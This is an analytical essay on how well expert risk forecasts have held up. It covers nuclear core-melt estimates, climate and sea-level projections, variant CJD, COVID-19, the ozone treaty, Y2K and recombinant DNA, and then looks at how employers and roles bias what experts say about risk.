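*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core melts in power reactors by the end of 2011: Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). The world's power reactors had operated for 14,766 reactor-years by then, so the rate was about 1 core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, more than five times the 1975 estimate.

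Four accidents are few enough that chance could have changed the count considerably. Rose and Sweeting calculated a 95% confidence interval from the long-run averages that fit a count of four. These run from 1.09 accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, which would give a 2.5% chance of four or more, to 10.24, which would give a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. The corresponding rates are 1 in 13,548 and 1 in 1,442 per reactor-year. The 1975 figure of 1 in 20,000 is below this range. At that rate, one would expect 0.74 core melts, and the probability of four or more would be about 0.7%.

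This result depends on which accidents are counted. Rose and Sweeting left out military and experimental reactors, including a reactor at Windscale in England that made material for weapons. They counted the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused them all. At Dumfries, the fuel melted in only one channel of a gas-cooled reactor. If that accident is included, two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, arguably should be too, because a little fuel also melted in each.

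Rasmussen's team had studied only American water-cooled reactors. That restriction matters more than any of these choices, because the reactors at Chernobyl and Dumfries had quite different designs. The table applies Rose and Sweeting's method to other counts.

| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 1,400 |
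| The same, with three for Fukushima | 6 | 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 1,100 |
| Water-cooled designs like those in the study | 2 | At most 14,766 | At least 1 in 7,400 | 1 in 61,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| United States | 1 | 3,731 | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 147,000 to 1 in 670 |

The range in the second row is too narrow because the Fukushima reactors did not fail independently. The last two ranges both include 1 in 20,000. If that rate were right, the chance of at least one core melt in the United States by 2011 would still have been 17%. So the American record alone cannot show that the study was wrong about American reactors.

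The rate also depends on when the count stops. Rose and Sweeting's count stops in the year of an accident, which raises the rate. Extending it to the end of 2025, with about 440 reactors operating and no further core melt, would add some 6,000 reactor-years and lower the rate to about 1 in 5,200, although many Japanese reactors stood idle for much of that time. The low end of the range would then be about 1 in 19,000, only just above the 1975 estimate.

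Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concluded from a Bayesian test that the accident record rules out the industry's risk assessments. That is a fair criticism of anyone who applied rates like 1 in 20,000 to all the world's reactors, but it is too strong for Rasmussen's team, who had warned against applying their figure even to the American reactors of the year 2000. The industry also never had a single estimate to refute. Rose and Sweeting report that later assessments of particular American and German reactors gave figures from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900.

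The 1975 figure was probably too low, by a factor of anywhere from close to one to more than ten.

### Why the figure was probably too low

The study's estimated failure rates for parts matched operating experience up to 1979 fairly well. Many agreed within a factor of 10, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. However, small coolant leaks were about ten times as frequent as the study had assumed.

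The accidents came from combinations of failures that the study had treated crudely. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow. An error rate for forgetting to open a valve does not cover deliberately turning off a working safety system. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the power lines and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators, so one event disabled both the main power supply and most of its backup.

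Rasmussen's team considered earthquakes and floods, and thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would change the overall risk much. They could not test that belief, because nobody had ever compared a list of possible core melts with the ones that actually happened. An estimated failure rate for a pump, by contrast, can be checked within months.

The team may also have underestimated how bad an accident could be. The study's highest estimate of property damage was $14 billion, with a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and decontamination after Fukushima at about 13.5 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. That exceeds the study's maximum even after adjusting for inflation, but three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and Japan may have chosen a more thorough clean-up than the team assumed.

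### Estimates from near misses

Lewis's panel had recommended learning more from minor incidents. Joseph Minarick and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory then examined about 19,400 reports that American plants had filed from 1969 to 1979. They reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 as possible first steps towards severe damage to a reactor's core. Minarick explained the method to the commissioners in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982).

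One of his examples came from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, where the emergency diesel generators were out of action for 7.5 hours. Nothing else went wrong, so the analysts calculated what might have happened:

- Plants lost outside power about 0.041 times a year, so the chance of losing it during those 7.5 hours was 3.5 in 100,000.
- There was a 75% chance that the plant would then fail to keep itself running on its own electricity.
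- There was a 50% chance that the staff could not get the generators going in time.
- There was a 10% chance that the one cooling pump driven by steam would also fail.

Multiplying these gives 1.3 in a million. Only the first figure came from counting. The other three were engineering judgements, so the calculation still relied on experts' opinions.

The analysts also weighted each failure by how easily they judged operators could have fixed it. A failure counted as 0.1 if someone could fix it quickly from the control room, 0.5 if someone had to go to the equipment, and 1 if nobody could fix it within 20 or 30 minutes. Eight failures of the backup water supply to the steam generators thus counted as 6.1. The plants had called on that supply an estimated 5,600 times, mostly in tests, which gave a failure rate of about 1 in 900. In a test, however, operators are calm and know what is happening.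 The supply also failed at Three Mile Island, where someone had left two valves closed, and the analysts counted that failure as 0.5 because the operators were confused.

To estimate the overall frequency of severe core damage, the analysts took the incidents in which something had actually gone wrong, such as a loss of outside power. They added up the chances that each would have led to such damage and divided by 432 reactor-years, which gave 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Minarick thought the method overestimated the frequency by a factor of about three, because it counted every failure that had happened as certain and also gave some probability to failures that had not. The published range was therefore 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000, or between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220.

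This was at least 34 times the 1975 figure. Much of it came from three events listed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission: Three Mile Island, a cable fire, and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California. Three Mile Island alone accounted for 1 in 432, about half of the upper estimate. The period, like Rose and Sweeting's, happened to end in the year of an accident.

Estimates for the 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama depended heavily on judgement. Minarick and colleagues put the chance that it would have led to severe core damage at 39%. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed the same fire with a similar event tree and got less than 0.4%. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) found that the industry's figures were lower for almost every event, and attributed this to a systematic difference between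 the two groups. The core survived the fire, which was the more likely outcome on either estimate.

American reactors ran for more than 3,000 reactor-years between 1980 and 2011. Even the lower near-miss rate implied about five cases of severe core damage in that time, but none occurred. Minarick had said that his estimate applied only to 1969–79, and Basin and colleagues, who worked for the same firm, warned that it could not predict anything because the plants kept changing. Two plants, for example, removed the strainers that had clogged their backup water pumps. So the estimate was too high as a forecast, though it may have described the 1970s reasonably well.

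Together, the two estimates give an official a useful range. The estimate that relied on experts to imagine possible accidents was probably too low. The other was based on a decade that included an accident, and it was too high for the decades that followed.

### Temperature projections

A temperature projection combines an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a theory of how much warming those gases cause. Climate scientists have specialist knowledge only of the theory. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested the two separately in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020).

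"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures measured afterwards. Ten were consistent with the observations, and the rest included both overestimates and underestimates. The study then corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions. Suppose a model predicted 0.3°C of warming per decade on the assumption that the heating effect of greenhouse gases would grow by 0.6 units, but it grew by only 0.4. With the actual growth, the same model would have predicted about 0.2°C, so the study would compare that figure with the measured warming. After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

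The correction made a large difference to a well-known projection that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. The scenario they thought most plausible gave about 50% more warming than occurred. Much of the excess arose because they expected more methane and more CFCs, which governments agreed to restrict under the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

Someone deciding in 1988 how high to build a dam had to use the uncorrected projections, so their score of ten out of 17 matters for such decisions. The corrected score of 14 out of 17 is better evidence about climate scientists' expertise. It is somewhat weaker evidence than such a score would normally be, because the projections covered overlapping years and several came from the same research groups. Over short periods, natural variation also makes the measured trend uncertain, so it is easier for a projection to count as "consistent" with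 it. But a theory that was badly wrong about the size of the warming would have failed most of these tests by now.

### Sea level and ice sheets

In *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) compared the actual rise in sea level with projections in the 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The report's middle projection was a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. The actual rise was about 9 cm.

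The 1996 report projected total sea-level rise more accurately than it projected the separate contributions. It underestimated the loss from ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm. An official who checked only the total would have thought that scientists understood ice sheets better than they did. The error in the ice-sheet estimate could grow, because the ice sheets hold enough water to raise the sea by tens of metres.

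Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues (2012) reached a less favourable result in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, which compared satellite measurements with projections from later IPCC reports. The sea was rising by 3.2 mm a year, 60% faster than the best estimate of 2 mm. How accurate the IPCC appears therefore depends on which report one picks, but neither check found that it had exaggerated. In 2007 its main projections for 2100 left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the scientists thought they understood it too poorly to give a figure.

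Jonathan Bamber and colleagues tried to fill that gap in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) by questioning 22 experts and weighting their answers with Cooke's Classical Model. For 5°C of warming, the pooled median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. For 2°C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm.

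These answers gave coastal planners a number for an outcome that the main projections had omitted. In 2021 the IPCC used them in its low-confidence projections and said it could not rule out a total sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 with very high emissions. Nobody can yet say whether the experts were right. A 2013 survey by Bamber and Willy Aspinall had produced a median of 29 cm and a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. The questions were not identical, but such a large change within a few years suggests that the experts' upper figures depend heavily on the latest research.

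One influential idea, published in 2016, was that tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight and expose still taller ones behind them. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues ran three ice-sheet models of the Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica and found this kind of runaway collapse unlikely there this century, so experts asked today might give lower high-end estimates. Scientists have never watched an ice sheet collapse, so each new model can change their opinions considerably.

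### Variant CJD

In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (variant CJD), a fatal brain disease. They had probably caught it by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Millions of people had eaten such beef.

*Predicting the CJD epidemic in humans* (Simon Cousens and colleagues, 1997) estimated an eventual total of 75 to 80,000 cases of variant CJD (vCJD). *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain* (Azra Ghani and colleagues, 2000) gave a range of 63 to 136,000 cases among people whose genes then seemed to make them susceptible. Annual deaths in the United Kingdom peaked at 28 in 2000. Total deaths reached 178 by 2016 and then stopped rising.

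The ranges were so wide because nobody knew how many people were infected or how long the disease took to appear. For example, 20 early deaths would be equally consistent with an eventual total of 200 or 20,000. They might be 10% of all deaths if the typical incubation period is short, or 0.1% if it is several decades.

The modellers did well on the usual test of calibration, because the true number, 178, fell inside both ranges. But it was very near the bottom, and the ranges contained little information. People who heard only "up to 136,000" got a figure more than 700 times too high. It would be unfair to score that figure as the modellers' forecast, because it was only their upper limit.

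The estimates improved with experience. In 2003, after annual deaths had begun to fall, Ghani and colleagues expected about 40 more deaths and at most several hundred, and between 50 and 60 followed. Some uncertainty remains because a survey published in 2013 found signs of the abnormal protein in 16 of 32,441 appendixes, or about one in 2,000. Most of these people may never become ill, but more cases could still appear if the incubation period lasts many decades.

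### COVID-19

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter (2021) tested ordinary experts rather than the makers of models. In April 2020, during Britain's first lockdown, they asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists, statisticians and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four quantities for the end of the year: COVID-19 deaths and infections in the United Kingdom, and the share of infected people who would die, both there and worldwide. Respondents also gave a range for each quantity that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

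| | Median forecast of UK deaths | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30,000 | 44% |
| Public | 25,000 | 12% |
| Target or outcome | About 75,000 | 75% |

The experts did much better than the public as a whole, and they also did better than the most numerate quarter of the public, whose ranges contained 16% of the true values. But the experts were overconfident and greatly underestimated the number of deaths.

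The 44% would be stronger evidence of overconfidence if it came from hundreds of unrelated questions. All 140 experts were scored against the same four answers, and one unexpectedly bad autumn affected most of those answers. Calleo found the same problem with related calibration questions. The bad autumn does not explain the gap between experts and the public, since it affected both groups.

Epidemiologists understand how a virus spreads when people behave in a given way. But to forecast deaths in December, the experts also had to guess when the government would lift the lockdown, how people would then behave, and when the government would impose another. They may have overestimated how well the measures then in force would work. A more transmissible variant also spread in the last weeks of the year.

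### Comparing the fields

| Estimate | Strength of theory | Feedback | Human behaviour | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts (1975) | Strong for parts, weak for combinations of failures | Frequent for parts, almost none for core melts | Operators, maintenance and regulation | Probably too low |
| Global temperature | Strong | Continuous measurements | Mostly emissions, which analysts can correct for | Small, in both directions |
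| Sea level | Strong for warming water, weak for ice sheets | Continuous measurements, but no collapse of an ice sheet | Mostly emissions | Slightly too low in 1996, with ice loss clearly too low |
| Variant CJD | Weak, because incubation and infections were unknown | None from earlier epidemics of the disease | Mostly in the past, when people ate infected beef | Ranges held the answer, but their upper ends were far too high |
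| COVID-19 | Moderate for spread, weak for policy | Daily counts, but few earlier pandemics | Central | Too low |

The pattern broadly fits the learning conditions. The best estimates were of global temperature, where scientists had a tested theory and a steady supply of measurements. But the three fields differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The strongest theory, plentiful feedback or a human influence that researchers could correct for afterwards could each explain the good record on temperature.

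Comparisons within a field are more informative, because much else stays the same. In all three fields, estimates were better when experts had more evidence to learn from. Reactor engineers estimated the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they often saw fail, more accurately than they foresaw the combinations of failures that melted cores. Climate scientists predicted total sea level better than changes in the ice sheets. Ghani and colleagues greatly narrowed their range of estimates once they had seen deaths begin to fall.

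Expert forecasts of COVID-19 were poor even though the experts could see each day's deaths. Feedback helps only if it concerns the question being forecast, and a death count from April contains little information about what a government will do in October.

Three fields are too few to show whether experts generally underestimate dangers. Experts underestimated core melts, ice loss and COVID-19 deaths, but if errors were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way by chance one time in four. These fields are also well known partly because something serious happened in them. An official who multiplied every expert estimate by five because of the reactor record would have made the near-miss estimate and the upper figures for variant CJD even less accurate.

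## Judging warnings that changed the outcome

James Hansen's 1988 temperature projection was too high partly because governments restricted CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They acted after chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The restrictions also make the ozone warning hard to judge. When people act on a warning and no harm follows, they may have averted a real danger, or there may never have been one.

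An analyst can learn little from the absence of harm if the precaution would probably have prevented it. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, harm is certain unless someone acts. If the precaution prevents such harm 95% of the time and no harm occurs, the chance that the warning was true falls only to 49%. If the precaution works just 10% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. The swine flu warning was easy to judge because the virus also did not appear in countries that had no mass vaccination programme.

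When almost everyone has taken an effective precaution, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it. She can model a world without the precaution, compare places that took it with places that did not, or test the feared mechanism in an experiment.

### Ozone: simulating the world without a treaty

In 1973, James Lovelock and colleagues reported that the air still held nearly all of the two main CFCs that had ever been made. They wrote that the gases were "no conceivable hazard", according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*. A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of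 them.

Estimates of ozone loss varied widely. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical magazine article, gives Molina and Rowland's early figure as 7% to 13% over a century. An American scientific panel put the eventual loss at 7.5% in 1976, and a later one put it at 16.5%, as Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion*. By 1984 the official estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. The next year, Joe Farman and colleagues reported that about 40% of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring.

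The estimates had covered reactions between gases. Over Antarctica, chlorine compounds also react on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold winter air. These reactions turn the compounds into forms that destroy ozone quickly when the sun returns. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, call the discovery a shock to scientists. The loss that Molina and Rowland had predicted much higher in the stratosphere also occurred, and researchers reported it in the late 1980s.

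Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a world without it, in which ozone-destroying gases keep increasing by 3% a year. By 2065, that world has lost about two-thirds of its ozone.

Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, doubt that governments would have let emissions grow for so long while evidence of damage mounted. They simulated only the years up to 2013, using the actual weather. Their first model run used the measured amounts of ozone-depleting gases and closely matched satellite readings. The second assumed that production had grown by 3% a year after 1987. In that run, the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by 2013, ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes more than doubled, to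 about 15%, and a hole opened over the Arctic in 2011.

Measurements of ultraviolet light at 17 sites also fit the simulations that include the Protocol, according to the review *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*. These matches are good evidence that the models have the chemistry right, but they cannot show the amount of CFCs that companies would have made without a treaty. The 2015 simulations also leave out part of the warning's effect, because both runs include the ban on CFCs in most spray cans that the United States had already imposed in 1978.

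Scientists were right to warn about CFCs and to identify chlorine as the cause of ozone loss, so restricting CFCs also limited the loss from cloud reactions that nobody had foreseen. WMO (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone deficit in 2025 peaked more than 25% below its 1990–2010 average, though a single year also depends on the weather. Scientists did miss one early source of the damage, the industrial solvent carbon tetrachloride. Guan and colleagues calculate that it accounted for 69% of the human contribution to ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in 1950. Modern instruments could have detected the resulting ozone loss by 1957.

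The concern was less accurate, because the danger proved "far worse than forecast" (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*). An analyst can assess this error without any simulation, since the ozone hole appeared before the treaty. Official estimates of ozone loss had been falling while the hole grew, so someone who relied on the latest estimate in 1984 would have been less worried than someone who relied on the one from 1976.

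### The year 2000 problem: comparing the prepared with the unprepared

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an article written soon afterwards. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that most Y2K repair work was unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he observes that supporters of the repairs could always credit them for the absence of serious problems. He looks instead at those who did little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italians confined repairs to critical systems. Many small American firms did nothing, and neither they nor the Italians had much trouble.

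This comparison is stronger than most because the people giving the warnings had said beforehand that the unprepared would suffer. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around 1 January 2000. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some countries. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* quotes a bank's representative as saying, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts." In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that sceptics had predicted little would happen even to schools, businesses and countries that had made few repairs.

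Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that early starters helped those who started late, and that large companies in Italy and Spain had acted even though their governments were less visibly active. It adds that a small firm could write its invoices by hand while it fixed a fault.

When a precaution also protects firms that didn't take it, comparing them with the firms that did can make it look useless. Suppose 30% of firms would fail if nobody made repairs. Half of all firms repair their systems, including programs that everyone uses, and only 1% of this half then fail. Because the shared programs now work, only 3% of the other firms fail. The failure rates differ by only two percentage points, but the repairs prevented failures at 29% of the first group and 27% of the second.

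Quiggin answers that officials had called for detailed checks of huge numbers of individual devices, which nobody abroad could have done for Italy. He also asks why Australia did not save money by copying Italy. His first point is stronger. A corrected program helps everyone who buys it, but an American bank that rewrites its own payroll system does nothing for a bank in Milan. As for his second point, some countries had to go first, though Australia probably could have waited.

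Events in 1999 also gave some evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had expected 35% of failures to occur that year, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs. This slightly overstates the case, because many organizations had already repaired their most important systems. But over 70% of companies in American surveys said they had experienced glitches before 2000, and the public hardly noticed. The fault was therefore real and common, but usually cheap to fix after it appeared.

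The Y2K bug did hurt some people. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Still, the prediction of widespread breakdown among those who hadn't prepared was a false alarm. It is less clear what would have happened to large banks without repairs, because nearly all of them made repairs.

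### Recombinant DNA: testing the feared mechanism

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Others worried about bacteria that made toxins or resisted antibiotics. In 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists to suspend some of these experiments.

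In February 1975, biologists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports that Berg noticed the biologists recognized the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. That summer, citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated whether Harvard should build a laboratory for the research. A review board of residents, including a nurse and a nun, recommended safeguards much like the scientists' own, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

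Researchers could test parts of this fear. Most used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. When British volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to enable K-12 to cause an epidemic.

Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH then tested the cancer virus scenario. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice at tiny doses, so that they could detect even a small danger. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The viral DNA could still cause infection if the researchers cut it out of the carrier DNA and injected it, so the copying had not made it harmless.

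Critics objected that some preparations, with two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, did infect mice when injected, though they were much less infectious than the virus itself. The critics were right that the experiments had not covered every combination of virus, bacterium and route into the body, but the danger that had prompted the pause now looked remote.

NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978 and within a few years had exempted most experiments with K-12. If the precautions had been containing a serious danger, accidents should have become more common as laboratories dropped them and did far more experiments. Nobody has documented an outbreak caused by K-12 carrying foreign DNA.

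When about 300 people met at Asilomar again in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, biologists had long regarded routine gene cloning as safe, but they still disagreed about whether the original pause had been wise. Some thought it had delayed useful research because of an imaginary danger. Others admired it as responsible caution when the risk was unknown, and it could have been responsible even if the danger was not real. Berg had called the guidelines "remarkably effective". They may have kept the public's trust, but if K-12 was harmless, they cannot have prevented many infections.

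The anniversary meeting also covered biological weapons, which the organizers had kept off the agenda in 1975, and research on dangerous pathogens. The K-12 experiments offer little reassurance about either. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had added a mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and that the altered virus killed mice that normally resist the disease. So the general worry that genetic engineering could make an organism more dangerous was correct, though the bacteria that alarmed people in 1975 were a poor example.

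### Reassurance that prompts its own refutation

A reassuring forecast can also change the outcome. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, was annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech. By his own account, he soon thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons that split others.

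Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay on artificial intelligence, use this story to argue that a leading expert's confident denial is weak evidence that a technology is far off. One reply is that Rutherford's speech provoked the idea, so its arrival the next day is less remarkable than it seems. Ord also mentions that Rutherford may have been trying to discourage interest in a dangerous subject, in which case the speech does not show what he believed.

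An analyst should record Rutherford's denial of atomic power as a mistaken forecast, even if it provoked Szilard to try to prove it wrong. If denials can have that effect, they are even less reassuring. Szilard's idea was not enough to produce power, because he did not know which element would sustain the reaction. The answer came from the discovery of uranium fission in Berlin in 1938, which owed nothing to Rutherford's speech. Rutherford would therefore probably have been wrong even if Szilard had never read about the speech. How much the speech hastened atomic power is unresolved.

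A denial may also be less confident than it sounds. In 1939, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When a colleague asked what he meant, he said 10%. He built the first reactor three years later, but that doesn't show his estimate was wrong, since events given a 10% chance should sometimes happen.

Neither story shows how often experts' denials are wrong. People who look for famous mistakes will find a few whether experts are wrong 1% of the time or half the time. To measure the rate, an analyst would have to sample denials as carefully as warnings.

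### A rule for recording these cases

An analyst should enter a warning as unresolved if people took a precaution that could have prevented the harm, and no comparison, experiment or well-tested model shows what would have happened without it. She should apply the rule to each claim separately, because one warning often contains several:

| Claim | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs destroy ozone | Hit | Measured losses, some from before the treaty |
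| Unrestricted growth in CFCs would have badly thinned the ozone layer | Hit | Models that reproduce the measured ozone |
| CFC use would have kept growing without a treaty | Unresolved | None |
| Computers would fail widely where few people had made repairs | False alarm | Italy and small firms |
| Large banks would have failed without repairs | Unresolved | Almost no unrepaired banks |
| K-12 carrying a tumour virus's DNA would spread cancer | False alarm | Tests in mice, and decades of use under looser rules |

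Leaving out the unresolved claims would bias the count. People are most likely to act on alarming, well-supported warnings, so they most often change the outcomes of those. The remaining claims come disproportionately from warnings that nobody took seriously. A reviewer who finds four true warnings, two false alarms and four unresolved claims should report the share of true warnings as 40% to 80%, not as the 67% she would get by leaving out the unresolved claims.

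She should write beside each unresolved entry what evidence would settle it. For the banks, that might be an old copy of a payroll program that someone could still run with the date set to January 2000.

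## Correcting for who worries and who is asked

An official can assess only the past warnings that reached her, and similar filters affect which concerns she hears today. Experts speak as employees, as members of a discipline, as people who chose to answer a survey, and as authors who had to agree on a joint text. Any of these roles can make their concern sound stronger or weaker than their knowledge justifies. She also has to work out how many separate opinions a long list of worried experts represents.

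### Employers and roles

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the American Society of Toxicology. One question was whether, if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. Another was whether animals' reactions to chemicals are generally a reliable guide to humans' reactions. The table shows the share who agreed. The American and Canadian figures come from *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues), and the British ones from *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996).

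| Survey and statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, study finds cancer | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada, animal tests in general | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Canada, study finds cancer | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain, animal tests in general | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| Britain, study finds cancer | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Toxicologists in industry did not distrust animal tests in general. In Britain they trusted the tests more than academics did, but they trusted them less when a test found cancer. The British difference over cancer findings is small enough to be due to chance, but industry toxicologists trusted those findings less than academics did in all three surveys.

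Employers may not have caused the whole difference. Women rated most hazards higher than men, and they made up 38% of the British academics but 23% of the industry group. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to trust a study that finds cancer, their larger share among academics would explain only about 3 points of the nearly 10-point gap. Academics also did more research and less risk assessment, which could explain more of it.

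The surveys do not show who was right. Most British toxicologists thought that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans, partly because some effects occur only at high doses. The saccharin case shows that such doubts can be correct. An official can make the doubts more credible by asking experts, before they learn a test's result, whether they accept its design.

People in different roles can disagree far more than this. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in almost 300 years of daily launches.

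NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68 (95% range 1 in 560 to 1 in 19). Feynman gathered opinions about the risk only after Challenger broke apart, so only the 110 later flights are a fair test of them. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight implied a 67% chance of at least one more loss over those flights, while the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 implied a chance of about 1 in 900. A further loss, such as Columbia, was therefore about 600 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

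The shuttle's managers and engineers had the same flight records, including those of the damaged booster seals. One seal had eroded to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. He thought managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or sincerely believed their own estimate of the risk because they communicated so poorly with their engineers.

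Engineers also disagreed with one another. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a failure caused by the main engines at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. If the consultant meant failures that would destroy a shuttle, his estimate implied only a 7% to 26% chance of that record. He may therefore have been too pessimistic, although NASA also improved the engines.

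An official should therefore question people at several levels separately and ask what record supports each number. The range safety officer had a record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Managers answered that those rockets had carried no crew, but the managers had no comparable count to support their own figure of 1 in 100,000.

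Some companies have paid for reassurance. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo, "Doubt is our product." In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Differences in the articles' quality did not explain the gap.

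A company's scientists may also know more than its public statements suggest. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the warming projections made by Exxon's scientists from 1977 to 2003 matched later temperatures. The company meanwhile stressed uncertainty in public. Internal estimates written before a controversy are therefore worth requesting.

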